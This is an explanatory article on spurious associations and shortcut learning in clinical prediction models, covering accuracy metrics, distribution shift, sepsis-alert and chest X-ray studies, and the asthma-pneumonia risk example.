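# Spurious associations in clinical prediction models and the limits of monitoring after deployment

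## Clinical prediction models and how their accuracy is measured

A clinical prediction model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates the probability that a patient has a diagnosis or will have a future outcome. These models range from short regression equations to neural networks that process whole images. Hospitals use them to decide whom to examine first, whom to treat and whom to monitor after discharge. The models learn from past patients' records which measurements correlated with which outcomes. Some of these correlations are spurious associations, which help prediction in the training data but do not hold, or do not mean what they seem to, on the wards where doctors later use the model. A model that relies on one can pass its tests and still mislead doctors about treatment. Whether anyone notices depends on what the usual accuracy metrics measure and when someone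 computes them.

### Inputs, outputs and outcome labels

A sepsis alert uses data from the electronic patient record. Sepsis is a reaction to severe infection that damages the body's own organs. Prompt antibiotics and fluids reduce deaths from it, so a few hours' warning is very useful. The Epic Sepsis Model, sold by the American records company Epic Systems, recalculates its score every 15 minutes for each patient in the emergency department or on a ward. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, describe its second version as an ensemble of decision trees that uses 66 features to produce a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not a probability.

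An image classifier takes pixels as input. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studies Google's mammography system, which computes a cancer score from the four standard X-ray views taken at a screening visit. A preset cut-off converts the score into a decision on whether to recall the woman.

Hospitals typically calculate a readmission score once, at discharge. The score uses data such as age, diagnoses, length of stay and earlier admissions to estimate the chance of an unplanned return within a set period, such as 30 days. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, lists readmission, complications and transfusion among the outcomes that models in that field predict.

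Scoring any of these predictions requires an outcome label, the recorded answer. For readmission, the label is an entry in the admissions system a month later. For sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues applied a rule to the record afterwards, based on an order for a body-fluid culture, an order for antibiotics and a worsening score for organ function. The choice of label can greatly change the result. When Kelly and colleagues counted every breast cancer found within 39 months of the screening visit, including those found between visits or at the next one, the system detected 54% of cancers and the first human reader detected 44%. When they used the same model and images but counted only the cancers that screening had picked up at the time, the system detected 91%.

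### The alert threshold

An alert needs a threshold, the score at or above which the software flags a patient. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags at that threshold, and specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag. Both measures group patients by outcome, which nobody knows yet when the alert fires. The figure that matters to the nurse who has to respond is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the outcome.

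In a hypothetical example, 2% of 10,000 patients have the outcome, and a model predicts it with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Outcome | No outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| No alert | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,140 alerts, 160 are true. The PPV is 14%, or about six false alerts for each true one. Overall accuracy is 89.8%, which sounds respectable until one works out that a model that never fired at all would score 98%. The low PPV comes from the rarity of the outcome, as the general formula makes plain:

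$$PPV = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{rate})}$$

Put in an outcome rate of 20% instead of 2%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, and the PPV rises to 67%.

Real alerts perform much like the invented one. Tuttle and colleagues studied 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area and found sepsis in 3.3% of them. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the model had a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a PPV of 14.5%.

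Choosing a threshold is a medical decision, because it sets how many false alarms people will accept for each true one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% means that surgeons accept up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each one that a cancer patient needed. Among 894 women, that threshold flagged 578, of whom 414 had cancer, and missed 20 cancers. Specificity was therefore 64%, far below that of the sepsis alert, but the PPV was 72% because nearly half of the women had cancer. Since PPV depends on the outcome rate, a PPV from one hospital can't be applied to another without knowing the rate in both.

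### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients with the outcome above those without it. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible threshold. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

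The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk, so it does not take the size of the predicted risks into account. Calibration does, because it measures how closely predicted risks agree with observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk will have the outcome.

A model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong risks, and the reverse is also possible. If the model's risks for the invented 10,000 patients were correct, averaging 14% among those it flags, halving every risk would leave the AUC unchanged because the patients would stay in the same order. But the predictions would then add up to 100 expected cases where 200 occur. If the hospital had set its alert at a risk of 10%, only patients whose true risk is 20% or more would still trigger it, so the sensitivity would fall. Conversely, giving all 10,000 patients a risk of 2%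 would match the observed rate, but the AUC would be 0.5. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the first problem by imagining ADNEX's probabilities divided by 100. The AUC would not change, but even a woman at extreme risk would be advised against the larger operation. The actual ADNEX model has a mild form of this problem. Its AUC in the 894 women was 0.91, but 23% more of them had cancer than it predicted.

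A model can also be well calibrated for a group of patients as a whole but not for smaller groups within it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 patients each have a predicted risk of 20%, and 40 of them have the outcome. If 30 of the 40 come from one ward of 100 patients and 10 from another, the prediction matches the overall rate but is too low for the first ward, where the rate was 30%, and too high for the second, where it was 10%. Van Calster and colleagues reserve the term "strong calibration" for risks that match the observed rate at every combination of inputs, and consider it unachievable in practice. A model that relies on a spurious association can therefore look well calibrated overall because its errors for different kinds of patient cancel out.

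When a model issues a new score every 15 minutes, analysts must also decide what counts as one prediction. In a preprint, Tuttle and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways on the same patients. They first used one score per hospital stay, which was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never had it, the highest of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86. Then they went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. The average AUC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. They argue that the per-stay method overstates the model's accuracy because it selects the score using the time sepsis began, which clinicians can't know in advance. The hourly results depend on the windows the analyst picks, but the method is closer to what staff experience.

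### From training data to monitoring

The Epic model has a fairly complete public history, which shows what can be learned about a model at each stage of its development and use. In training, the developer fits the model to data from past patients with recorded outcome labels. Epic released the first version in 2018 and the second in 2022. Hospitals can tune the second version further on data from their own past patients.

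The developer then runs an internal test on patients from the same population who were not used to fit the model. Epic itself reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites for the second version of its model. An internal test can show whether the model has merely memorised individual patients, but not whether an association peculiar to those hospitals will hold elsewhere, because the association is present in both the training and test patients.

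External validation tests the finished model on patients from other hospitals or periods. Tuttle and colleagues cite AUCs for the first version of Epic's sepsis model ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, which match or exceed Epic's figures. When each prediction was scored separately over the next four hours, the AUCs were 0.75 to 0.86, a smaller drop than the one in Boston. The thresholds varied much more: to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. A higher AUC also didn't always mean a higher PPV. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, and a PPV of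 20%. Oregon Health & Science University had an AUC of only 0.85, but its PPV was higher, at 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common among its encounters. All four systems had tuned the model on their own patients beforehand, so these results do not apply to a hospital that installs it untuned.

Before a hospital deploys a model and turns on its alerts, it can run the model in silent mode, where clinicians don't see the scores. The Boston hospitals were doing this when Tuttle and colleagues collected their data. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using the second version for real-time prediction, and more than 100 organisations still using the first.

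Post-deployment monitoring means repeatedly checking a model's inputs, outputs or accuracy while it is in clinical use. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, searched the literature up to late 2023 and found 39 publications that specified how to do it. Most relied on the measures above (AUC, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values) and gave few reasons for the choice. Only nine described a method that had been tested or used in a clinic.

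The mammography system shows how early monitoring can matter. Kelly and colleagues ran it silently at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24, with thresholds they had set on images from 2016. Follow-up outcomes were not yet available, so they tracked the share of women the system would have recalled. After about two weeks, this was 11.3% in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team had aimed to stay within two percentage points of that reader. They raised the thresholds, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, the latter still well outside that target. The AUC was 0.98, the same as in the retrospective test, so a team tracking only the AUC would have had no reason to change the thresholds.

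### Three forms of distribution shift

Kelly and colleagues attribute the excess recalls to distribution shift, which is a change in the patients, the measurements or the relation between inputs and outcome, compared with the data used to build or test the model. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) distinguish between changes in the distribution of the inputs, in the rate of the outcome, and in the relation between the two.

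New equipment changes a model's inputs. In the retrospective part of the mammography study, the system recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer Hologic scanner and 6.3% of those whose images came from its predecessor. The two scanners imaged different women, so differences between patients may explain part of the gap, but a new scanner can alter every image at once without any change in disease. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that setting a separate threshold for each device cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. Most earlier writers call a change in the inputs covariate shift only if the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* drops that condition, on the grounds that an unmeasured factor can change both the inputs and their relation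 to the outcome.

Wong and colleagues put the baseline rate of sepsis at 7.1% of encounters in Oregon and 2.2% in Cleveland. If the invented model, with its sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%, were applied to 10,000 patients in each place, it would produce 568 true alerts and 929 false ones in Oregon, a PPV of 38%, and 176 true and 978 false in Cleveland, a PPV of 15%. Risk estimates calibrated for Oregon would be too high in Cleveland. These calculations assume that patients with sepsis are alike in both places, and that patients without it are too, which is seldom quite true. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, mention a chest X-ray model that performed poorly when moved between hospitals with different rates and types of pneumonia.

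A new guideline alone can change the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome. Feng and colleagues imagine a hospital that revises its treatment of low blood pressure, after which the same medication history implies a different pressure later on. The pandemic changed such relations on a much larger scale. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off the first version of the Epic alert because it was firing spuriously. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, explain that covid-19 had altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, because a fever now often had another cause. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first covid-19 case to 21% three weeks after it, while the number of patients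 in hospital fell by 35%. Without outcome labels, we cannot tell whether this rise came from a change in the relation between inputs and outcome or from a change in the mix of patients. People with milder illness were staying away, so the patients who remained were sicker, and some of the additional alerts may have been correct.

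## What makes an association spurious and why models learn it

The link between fever and bacterial sepsis weakened in 2020, which shows that a sound association can become misleading within a year. A definition of "spurious" therefore has to cover where and when doctors use a model, as well as the data it learned from.

### The definition

An association that helps prediction in the training data is spurious if it does not hold where doctors use the model, or if it holds there but does not mean what it seems to. A shortcut is a spurious association that a model relies on instead of the clinical signal its developers meant it to learn. A spurious association in a dataset is not a shortcut for a model that does not use it.

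The words "does not hold" need some care. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, describe a shortcut in terms of P(y|z), the probability of the outcome y given a misleading input z. In the training data this probability is close to the one that the full set of inputs would give, so a model can get by on z alone, and it fails when P(y|z) changes. Taken literally, this would condemn every predictor, because the probability of disease given any finding changes with the outcome rate, as the PPV did between Oregon and Cleveland. The likelihood ratio avoids the problem:

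$$LR(z) = \frac{P(z \mid \text{outcome})}{P(z \mid \text{no outcome})}$$

The likelihood ratio compares how common an input is among patients with the outcome and among those without. In an invented example, a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 60% of patients with pneumonia and 6% of those without, so the ratio is 10. It can stay near 10 in a hospital where pneumonia is rare, even though a smaller share of patients with the shadow will have pneumonia there. An association fails to hold when its ratio is far from 1 in the training data but near 1 or on the opposite side of 1 on the wards where doctors use the model. The failure can be partial. Fever became more common among patients without bacterial sepsis in 2020, so its ratio fell, but probably not all the way to 1.

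The second half of the definition covers associations that hold but still mislead. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, which shows up on later X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, warn that a model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Such a model might pass tests at several hospitals but miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and doesn't yet have a tube.

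### Two hospitals with different disease rates

A model can score well without using any information about the patient's body. In an invented example, two hospitals each contribute 1,000 X-rays to a dataset, and 30% of patients at the first and 3% at the second have the disease. The model detects only which hospital took the image, and it assigns a risk of 30% to every patient at the first and 3% to every patient at the second.

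The AUC is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one patient with the disease and one without, that the model ranks correctly, with a tied score counted as half a correct ranking. The 330 patients with the disease and 1,670 without make 551,100 pairs. In 291,000 of them, the patient with the disease comes from the first hospital and the other patient from the second, so the ranking is right. In 21,000, the hospitals are reversed and the ranking is wrong. In the remaining 239,100, both patients come from the same hospital and have the same score.

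$$AUC = \frac{291{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 239{,}100}{551{,}100} \approx 0.745$$

So the model has an AUC of about 0.75 on the pooled data. Within either hospital, everyone has the same score, so every pair is tied and the AUC is 0.5. The likelihood ratio of "taken at the first hospital" is 2.2 in the pooled data and exactly 1 within that hospital. The model would still pass a calibration check, because 30% of the patients given a 30% risk do have the disease.

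Zech and colleagues found a similar result in real data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained neural networks to detect pneumonia. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. Ranking the pooled test images from Mount Sinai and the NIH by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. This AUC is higher than the one in the invented example because the gap in rates was wider and nearly three quarters of the test images came from the low-rate hospital.

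A network trained on both hospitals' images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same pool, but this figure overstated how well it would perform at any one hospital. Its AUC was only 0.805 among the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 among the NIH ones, close to the 0.802 and 0.750 of networks trained at each hospital separately. In Indiana, which had supplied no training data, it scored 0.815. The two single-hospital networks scored 0.756 and 0.725 there, so the pooled network may well have been the best of the three in Indiana.

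To test whether the gap in rates was responsible, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
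| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the pooled images. When pneumonia rates were equal, the two AUCs were about the same. The table also suggests that the networks did worse on unfamiliar images as the imbalance grew, but that evidence is weaker because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

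Some of the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals came from how the images were labelled. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two datasets used. A network that recognises the hospital can therefore learn local reporting habits as well as local disease rates.

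### Neighbouring problems

Fever is a good predictor of sepsis, and a shadow on an X-ray is a good predictor of pneumonia, because each is an effect of the disease. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, defines them as "non-causal, task-irrelevant signals" that predict well in training but are unstable under distribution shift. Irrelevance and instability distinguish shortcuts from useful signs, because most of what doctors look for in a diagnosis also does not cause the disease.

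Overfitting to chance is different from learning a spurious association. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that image networks can find patterns even in datasets made entirely of random numbers. Such a pattern exists only in the training sample, so an internal test reveals the problem, whereas a spurious association also holds in the internal test data. Zech and colleagues stress this point, noting that all their results, good and bad, came from images the networks had not seen in training.

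Data leakage happens when information about the test answers gets into training. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* describes one form, the "doppelgänger problem", in which near-copies of the training cases turn up in the test set. The paper counts leakage among the sources of shortcuts, and a model that has memorised a patient is indeed not detecting the disease. But leakage needs a different remedy from other shortcuts. Putting all of a patient's images on the same side of the split, as Zech and colleagues did for the two hospitals that supplied their training data, removes this kind of leakage but leaves any difference between hospitals in the data. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review of work published up to 2024, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues conclude that most machine-learning studies in medical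 imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

Spurious associations can arise from confounding, in which a third factor affects both the input and the outcome. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) diagrams the typical case, in which a confounder influences both the disease and another attribute of the patient, and the image shows signs of both. A model can then predict the disease from signs of the other attribute. But a confounded association is not always spurious. Grey hair predicts death within ten years because age causes both. Changing hair colour would not change the risk of death, but grey hair would be a usable, if crude, predictor in almost any population.

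A demographic proxy is an input, such as a postcode, that can indirectly indicate a patient's age, sex or race. Whether it is a legitimate or spurious predictor depends on why the demographic group and the outcome are associated in the training data, and whether they are still associated where doctors use the model.

### Age, portable scanners and race

Age mostly passes this test. Older patients have more of nearly every disease, in nearly every hospital, and signs of age are visible in their bodies. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could accurately predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other institutions. But a dataset can distort the effect of age. In the pneumonia study, the Mount Sinai patients were 63 years old on average and the NIH patients 47. In the pooled images, signs of older age therefore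 also indicated that a patient came from Mount Sinai, where the pneumonia rate was nearly thirty times as high. A model trained on that pool could easily give age more weight than is justified within either hospital. Part of the association between age and pneumonia would then be real and part spurious, and a single coefficient or network weight would not separate the two.

A portable scanner is a harder case because staff wheel it to the bedside when a patient is too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so its use is a sign of severe illness. Even among portable images from Mount Sinai, the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, and a network correctly identified the department for every image in the test set. It could do this because the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were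 stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only after looking through the images by hand.

Whether the portable-scanner marker is spurious depends on what the model is for. If a hospital wants to know which inpatients are likely to have pneumonia, the marker is useful and may work well at other hospitals. If a doctor wants a second opinion on the lungs, the marker is spurious even where it predicts pneumonia, because the doctor already knows that the patient was too ill to move and would mistake that fact for a finding in the image. The reversed colours are easier to judge because they come from the way one hospital stored its files, and a software update could remove them.

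Radiologists generally assume that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks that could, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, including on images from other hospitals. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. The networks could still predict race after the researchers removed information about bone density, and in most cases they needed only a ninth of the image. The researchers did not find out what the networks were detecting. In the heart-ultrasound study, by contrast, the networks predicted race less accurately than age or sex, did so poorly at other institutions, and seemed to rely on known confounders. Both results may be right, because the studies used different kinds of image.

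Neither result shows that a model for diagnosing disease uses race. Gichoya and colleagues say that the ability to detect race matters mainly because a network can pick up differences between racial groups that stem from who received a diagnosis or who could get care. Those differences may not match the true differences in disease, and radiologists checking the network's work would not see it picking them up. Race inferred from an X-ray becomes a spurious predictor when the training data link race to the outcome label in a way that does not hold, or does not reflect disease, among the patients whom doctors later assess.

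### Training rewards anything that predicts

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, written θ, to make its average error on past patients as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the set of inputs from patient i, $y_i$ is the outcome label, $f_\theta$ is the model and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The formula does not account for why an input predicts the outcome or whether it will do so elsewhere. In the two-hospital example, a model that predicts the overall rate of 16.5% for every patient has an average squared error of 0.138. Learning to recognise the hospital cuts that error by 13%, to 0.120, so any training method that can find the difference between the hospitals will use it.

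Sometimes a model can get the best possible score on the training population only by using a spurious association. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure and gives the example of a network for diagnosing skin lesions. A 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues found that the network relied heavily on the ink surgeons use to mark suspicious spots. The surgeon may have based that suspicion on things the photograph does not show, so a model that ignored the ink would do worse on those photographs. But the ink would not be there if the model were used to help decide which lesions are suspicious.

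The first covid-19 detectors are a more extreme case. Many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the collections also distinguished infected from uninfected patients. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models built this way owed most of their performance to shortcuts. According to *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, the cues included the fonts hospitals used for text on the image and whether the patient had been lying down for a portable scan or standing up.

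Müller and Berens find that a model relies more heavily on a shortcut the stronger the confounding in its training data. This agrees with the pneumonia experiment, where larger gaps between the hospitals gave larger gains on the pooled test.

### Simple cues, and what happens when one is removed

Neural networks also tend to learn simple features first. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* describes a horse detector trained on photographs from Spain, which could rely on green grass and would then fail in snowy Siberia. The paper proposes treating any feature that is easy to learn with suspicion. This suits many of the known shortcuts, but it is too broad as a general rule for medicine, where age is both easy to learn and informative.

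On chest X-rays, one such cue is the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. It has a fixed shape and high contrast, whereas pneumonia can be a faint haze anywhere in the lungs. Zech and colleagues shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, a common practice that lets developers reuse networks trained on ordinary photographs. They note that shrinking the images discards fine detail of the disease and can make a network rely more on other cues.

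Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images leave traces almost everywhere in an image.

In December 2024, Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and colleagues at Dartmouth Health, a hospital group in New England, published a deliberately absurd demonstration. They trained small image networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUCs as 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Both are modest, but well above the 0.5 expected if knee X-rays held no information about diet.

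ZME Science reports that models could also predict the patient's sex (98.7%), clinical site (98.2%) and race (92.1%) from the same images. It calls these figures accuracy, but it also uses that word for the beer and beans AUCs, so these may be AUCs too. The figure for site is plausible either way. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), an earlier conference abstract, reported identifying the clinical centre from knee X-rays with over 95% accuracy, and found that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between centres.

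Some of the success in predicting beer drinking may not depend on quirks of the equipment. Men drink more beer than women on average, so a network that can tell a man's knee from a woman's can predict beer drinking better than chance. That link would probably hold at another hospital, so it is spurious only in the second sense, because it seems to reveal something about knees but reflects a difference in drinking between men and women.

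When the team tried to remove cues such as the scanner's manufacturer or the site, the networks learned others. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* calls these attempts "marginally successful" and quotes Hill as saying that a model prevented from learning one element will learn another that it had ignored. Neither account gives the drop in AUC, so it is hard to tell how fully the new cues replaced the old ones. The researchers also caution that a network's ability to learn site or sex when trained to do so does not prove that it uses them when trained for something else. The same caveat applies to the work on race.

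### Equal test scores, different models

Training can also produce a shortcut when a sound model would score just as well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that perform equally well on new data from the same source. In a structural failure, the shortcut scores better than a sound model on such data, so repeating the training should produce the same defect. When the process is underspecified, something arbitrary determines which of the equally good models it returns.

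To demonstrate this, they trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets the numbers a network starts from. Ten versions of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease had similar AUCs on the standard test set. On images from a type of camera absent from the training data, the AUCs varied significantly more, even allowing for the smaller number of images. Two of the versions had almost identical calibration curves for each of the four camera types in the training data but clearly different ones for the fifth. Ten versions of a skin-condition model differed in how accurate they were for patients with different skin types, but the variation looked larger than chance would explain for only one skin type, and the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

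Their most detailed clinical example is a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They trained 15 versions on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, using three network designs and five seeds for each. On a measure that summarises PPV across all levels of sensitivity, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 out of 100. They then altered the records used for testing by shifting the time of day of every event and removing blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The timing and choice of blood tests partly reflect hospital routine, since most patients have blood taken in the morning, and those whose doctors are worried about them have it taken at other hours too.

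All the versions did worse on the altered records, and their scores spread further apart. Two that differed only in their random seed changed many of their decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. Some of the drop may come from losing real medical information, because kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests have some value. The wider spread is stronger evidence, because it shows that models with nearly the same score on the original data relied on these cues to very different degrees. In a preliminary test, a version trained without any record of the time did just as well on the original data, so a hospital choosing among these models by their test scores would have had no reason to prefer it.

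## Predictors that record what clinicians already suspect or have done

The models for acute kidney injury depended partly on when patients had blood taken and which tests their doctors chose. These cues are informative because staff order more tests, write more notes and give more drugs when patients look unwell. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. The severely ill had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest patients, and nearly seven times as many with medication orders. A model could rank these patients fairly well by how ill they were by counting the entries in their records.

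*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations. The study's models used only administrative data and the care team's activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. Their accuracy approached that published for models that used the full record.

### The hour of a blood test

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 common laboratory tests in all 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals over one year in 2005–06. For each test, it compared how well the result predicted survival three years later with how well the hour, the day of the week and the frequency of orders did. A later review, *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, summarises the study as finding that the time of an order predicts death, in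 some cases better than the result does. As in the kidney-injury records, an order outside the morning routine can signal a doctor's concern.

In an invented example, 1,000 patients have a white-cell count. Nurses take 900 of the samples on the 6 a.m. round, and 5% of those patients die within three years. Doctors order the other 100 at 3 a.m. because something looks wrong, and 20% of those patients die within three years. A 3 a.m. sample then has a likelihood ratio of 3.6 for death, whatever the count is. If the hospital moves its routine round to 3 a.m., nearly everyone has a 3 a.m. sample and the ratio falls to about 1. A model that had learned the old pattern would overestimate the risk for hundreds of patients whose health and blood counts had not changed.

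The review also describes how this effect can be mistaken for biology. Glucose in critically ill patients seemed to follow a 24-hour rhythm, which researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of the rhythm to more frequent sampling of sicker patients.

### Four separate problems

Yang and colleagues distinguish four problems that arise when a model learns from hospital records. One is that the model uses information that was not yet available at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code, a later note or an unreported laboratory result. This is a form of data leakage, and the remedy is to rebuild the record as it stood when the model ran. Doing so takes care, because a blood result can appear hours after the sample is drawn, and the final value in a database may differ from the one staff saw at the time.

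Inputs that reflect a clinician's suspicion can pass a leakage check. Doctors order a lactate test when they think a patient may have sepsis, and the order may be in the record well before the model makes its prediction, so its timing does not rule it out as an input. But a high score that depends on the order does not show that the model detected the problem before the doctor did.

Clinicians' actions can also define the outcome label. If a hospital dates sepsis from the first dose of antibiotics, the label records a decision to treat, which may come some time after the illness began. Billing codes can also depend on treatment. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives the example of albumin, a fluid that costs more than salt solutions. Patients who receive albumin are more likely to get a sepsis billing code, while patients given salt solutions get one only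 in the most severe cases. A model trained on such codes could learn that albumin predicts sepsis.

Finally, past treatment may have changed the outcomes in the training data. A patient who survives because doctors gave antibiotics early is recorded as a survivor, and the model learns that similar patients do well. The label and timestamps are correct, but the model predicts how such patients fare when doctors treat them as they did before.

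### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case of this last problem, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), comes from an American project of the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict death from pneumonia. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a weight. Another method produced readable rules. According to one of them, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

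The rule accurately described the data. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that these patients died at a lower rate than the general population. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Using the rule to decide whom to admit would be dangerous, because a hospital that sent patients with asthma home as low-risk would take away the care that had kept their risk low.

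A model trained on past patients estimates the risk of death averaged over the care they received:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = \sum_{a} P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, a)\, P(a \mid \text{asthma})$$

Here $a$ stands for the type of care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of patients with asthma go to intensive care, where 5% die, and 10% get ordinary care, under which 25% die. Their overall death rate is 7%, below an average of 11% for all pneumonia patients. The model's prediction of 7% is well calibrated, and the model would pass external validation at any hospital where doctors treated asthma in the same way. But if 25% of all patients with asthma would die under ordinary care, moving them all to it would raise their death rate from 7% to 25%. It would be unethical to withhold intensive care to measure the true rate.

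The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They could have fixed it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they decided against using the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received more aggressive care, for instance, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression because they could change the weight it gave to asthma, even though it was less accurate and had also learned that asthma lowered risk.

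Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients of whom 10.9% had died, and fitted a model that is both accurate and readable. It adds up a separate contribution from each input, and from a few pairs of inputs:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death, $\beta_0$ sets the baseline risk, and each $f$ is a curve or heat map that a doctor can inspect. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The graph for asthma sloped downwards, and an expert could flatten or redraw it without changing the rest of the model.

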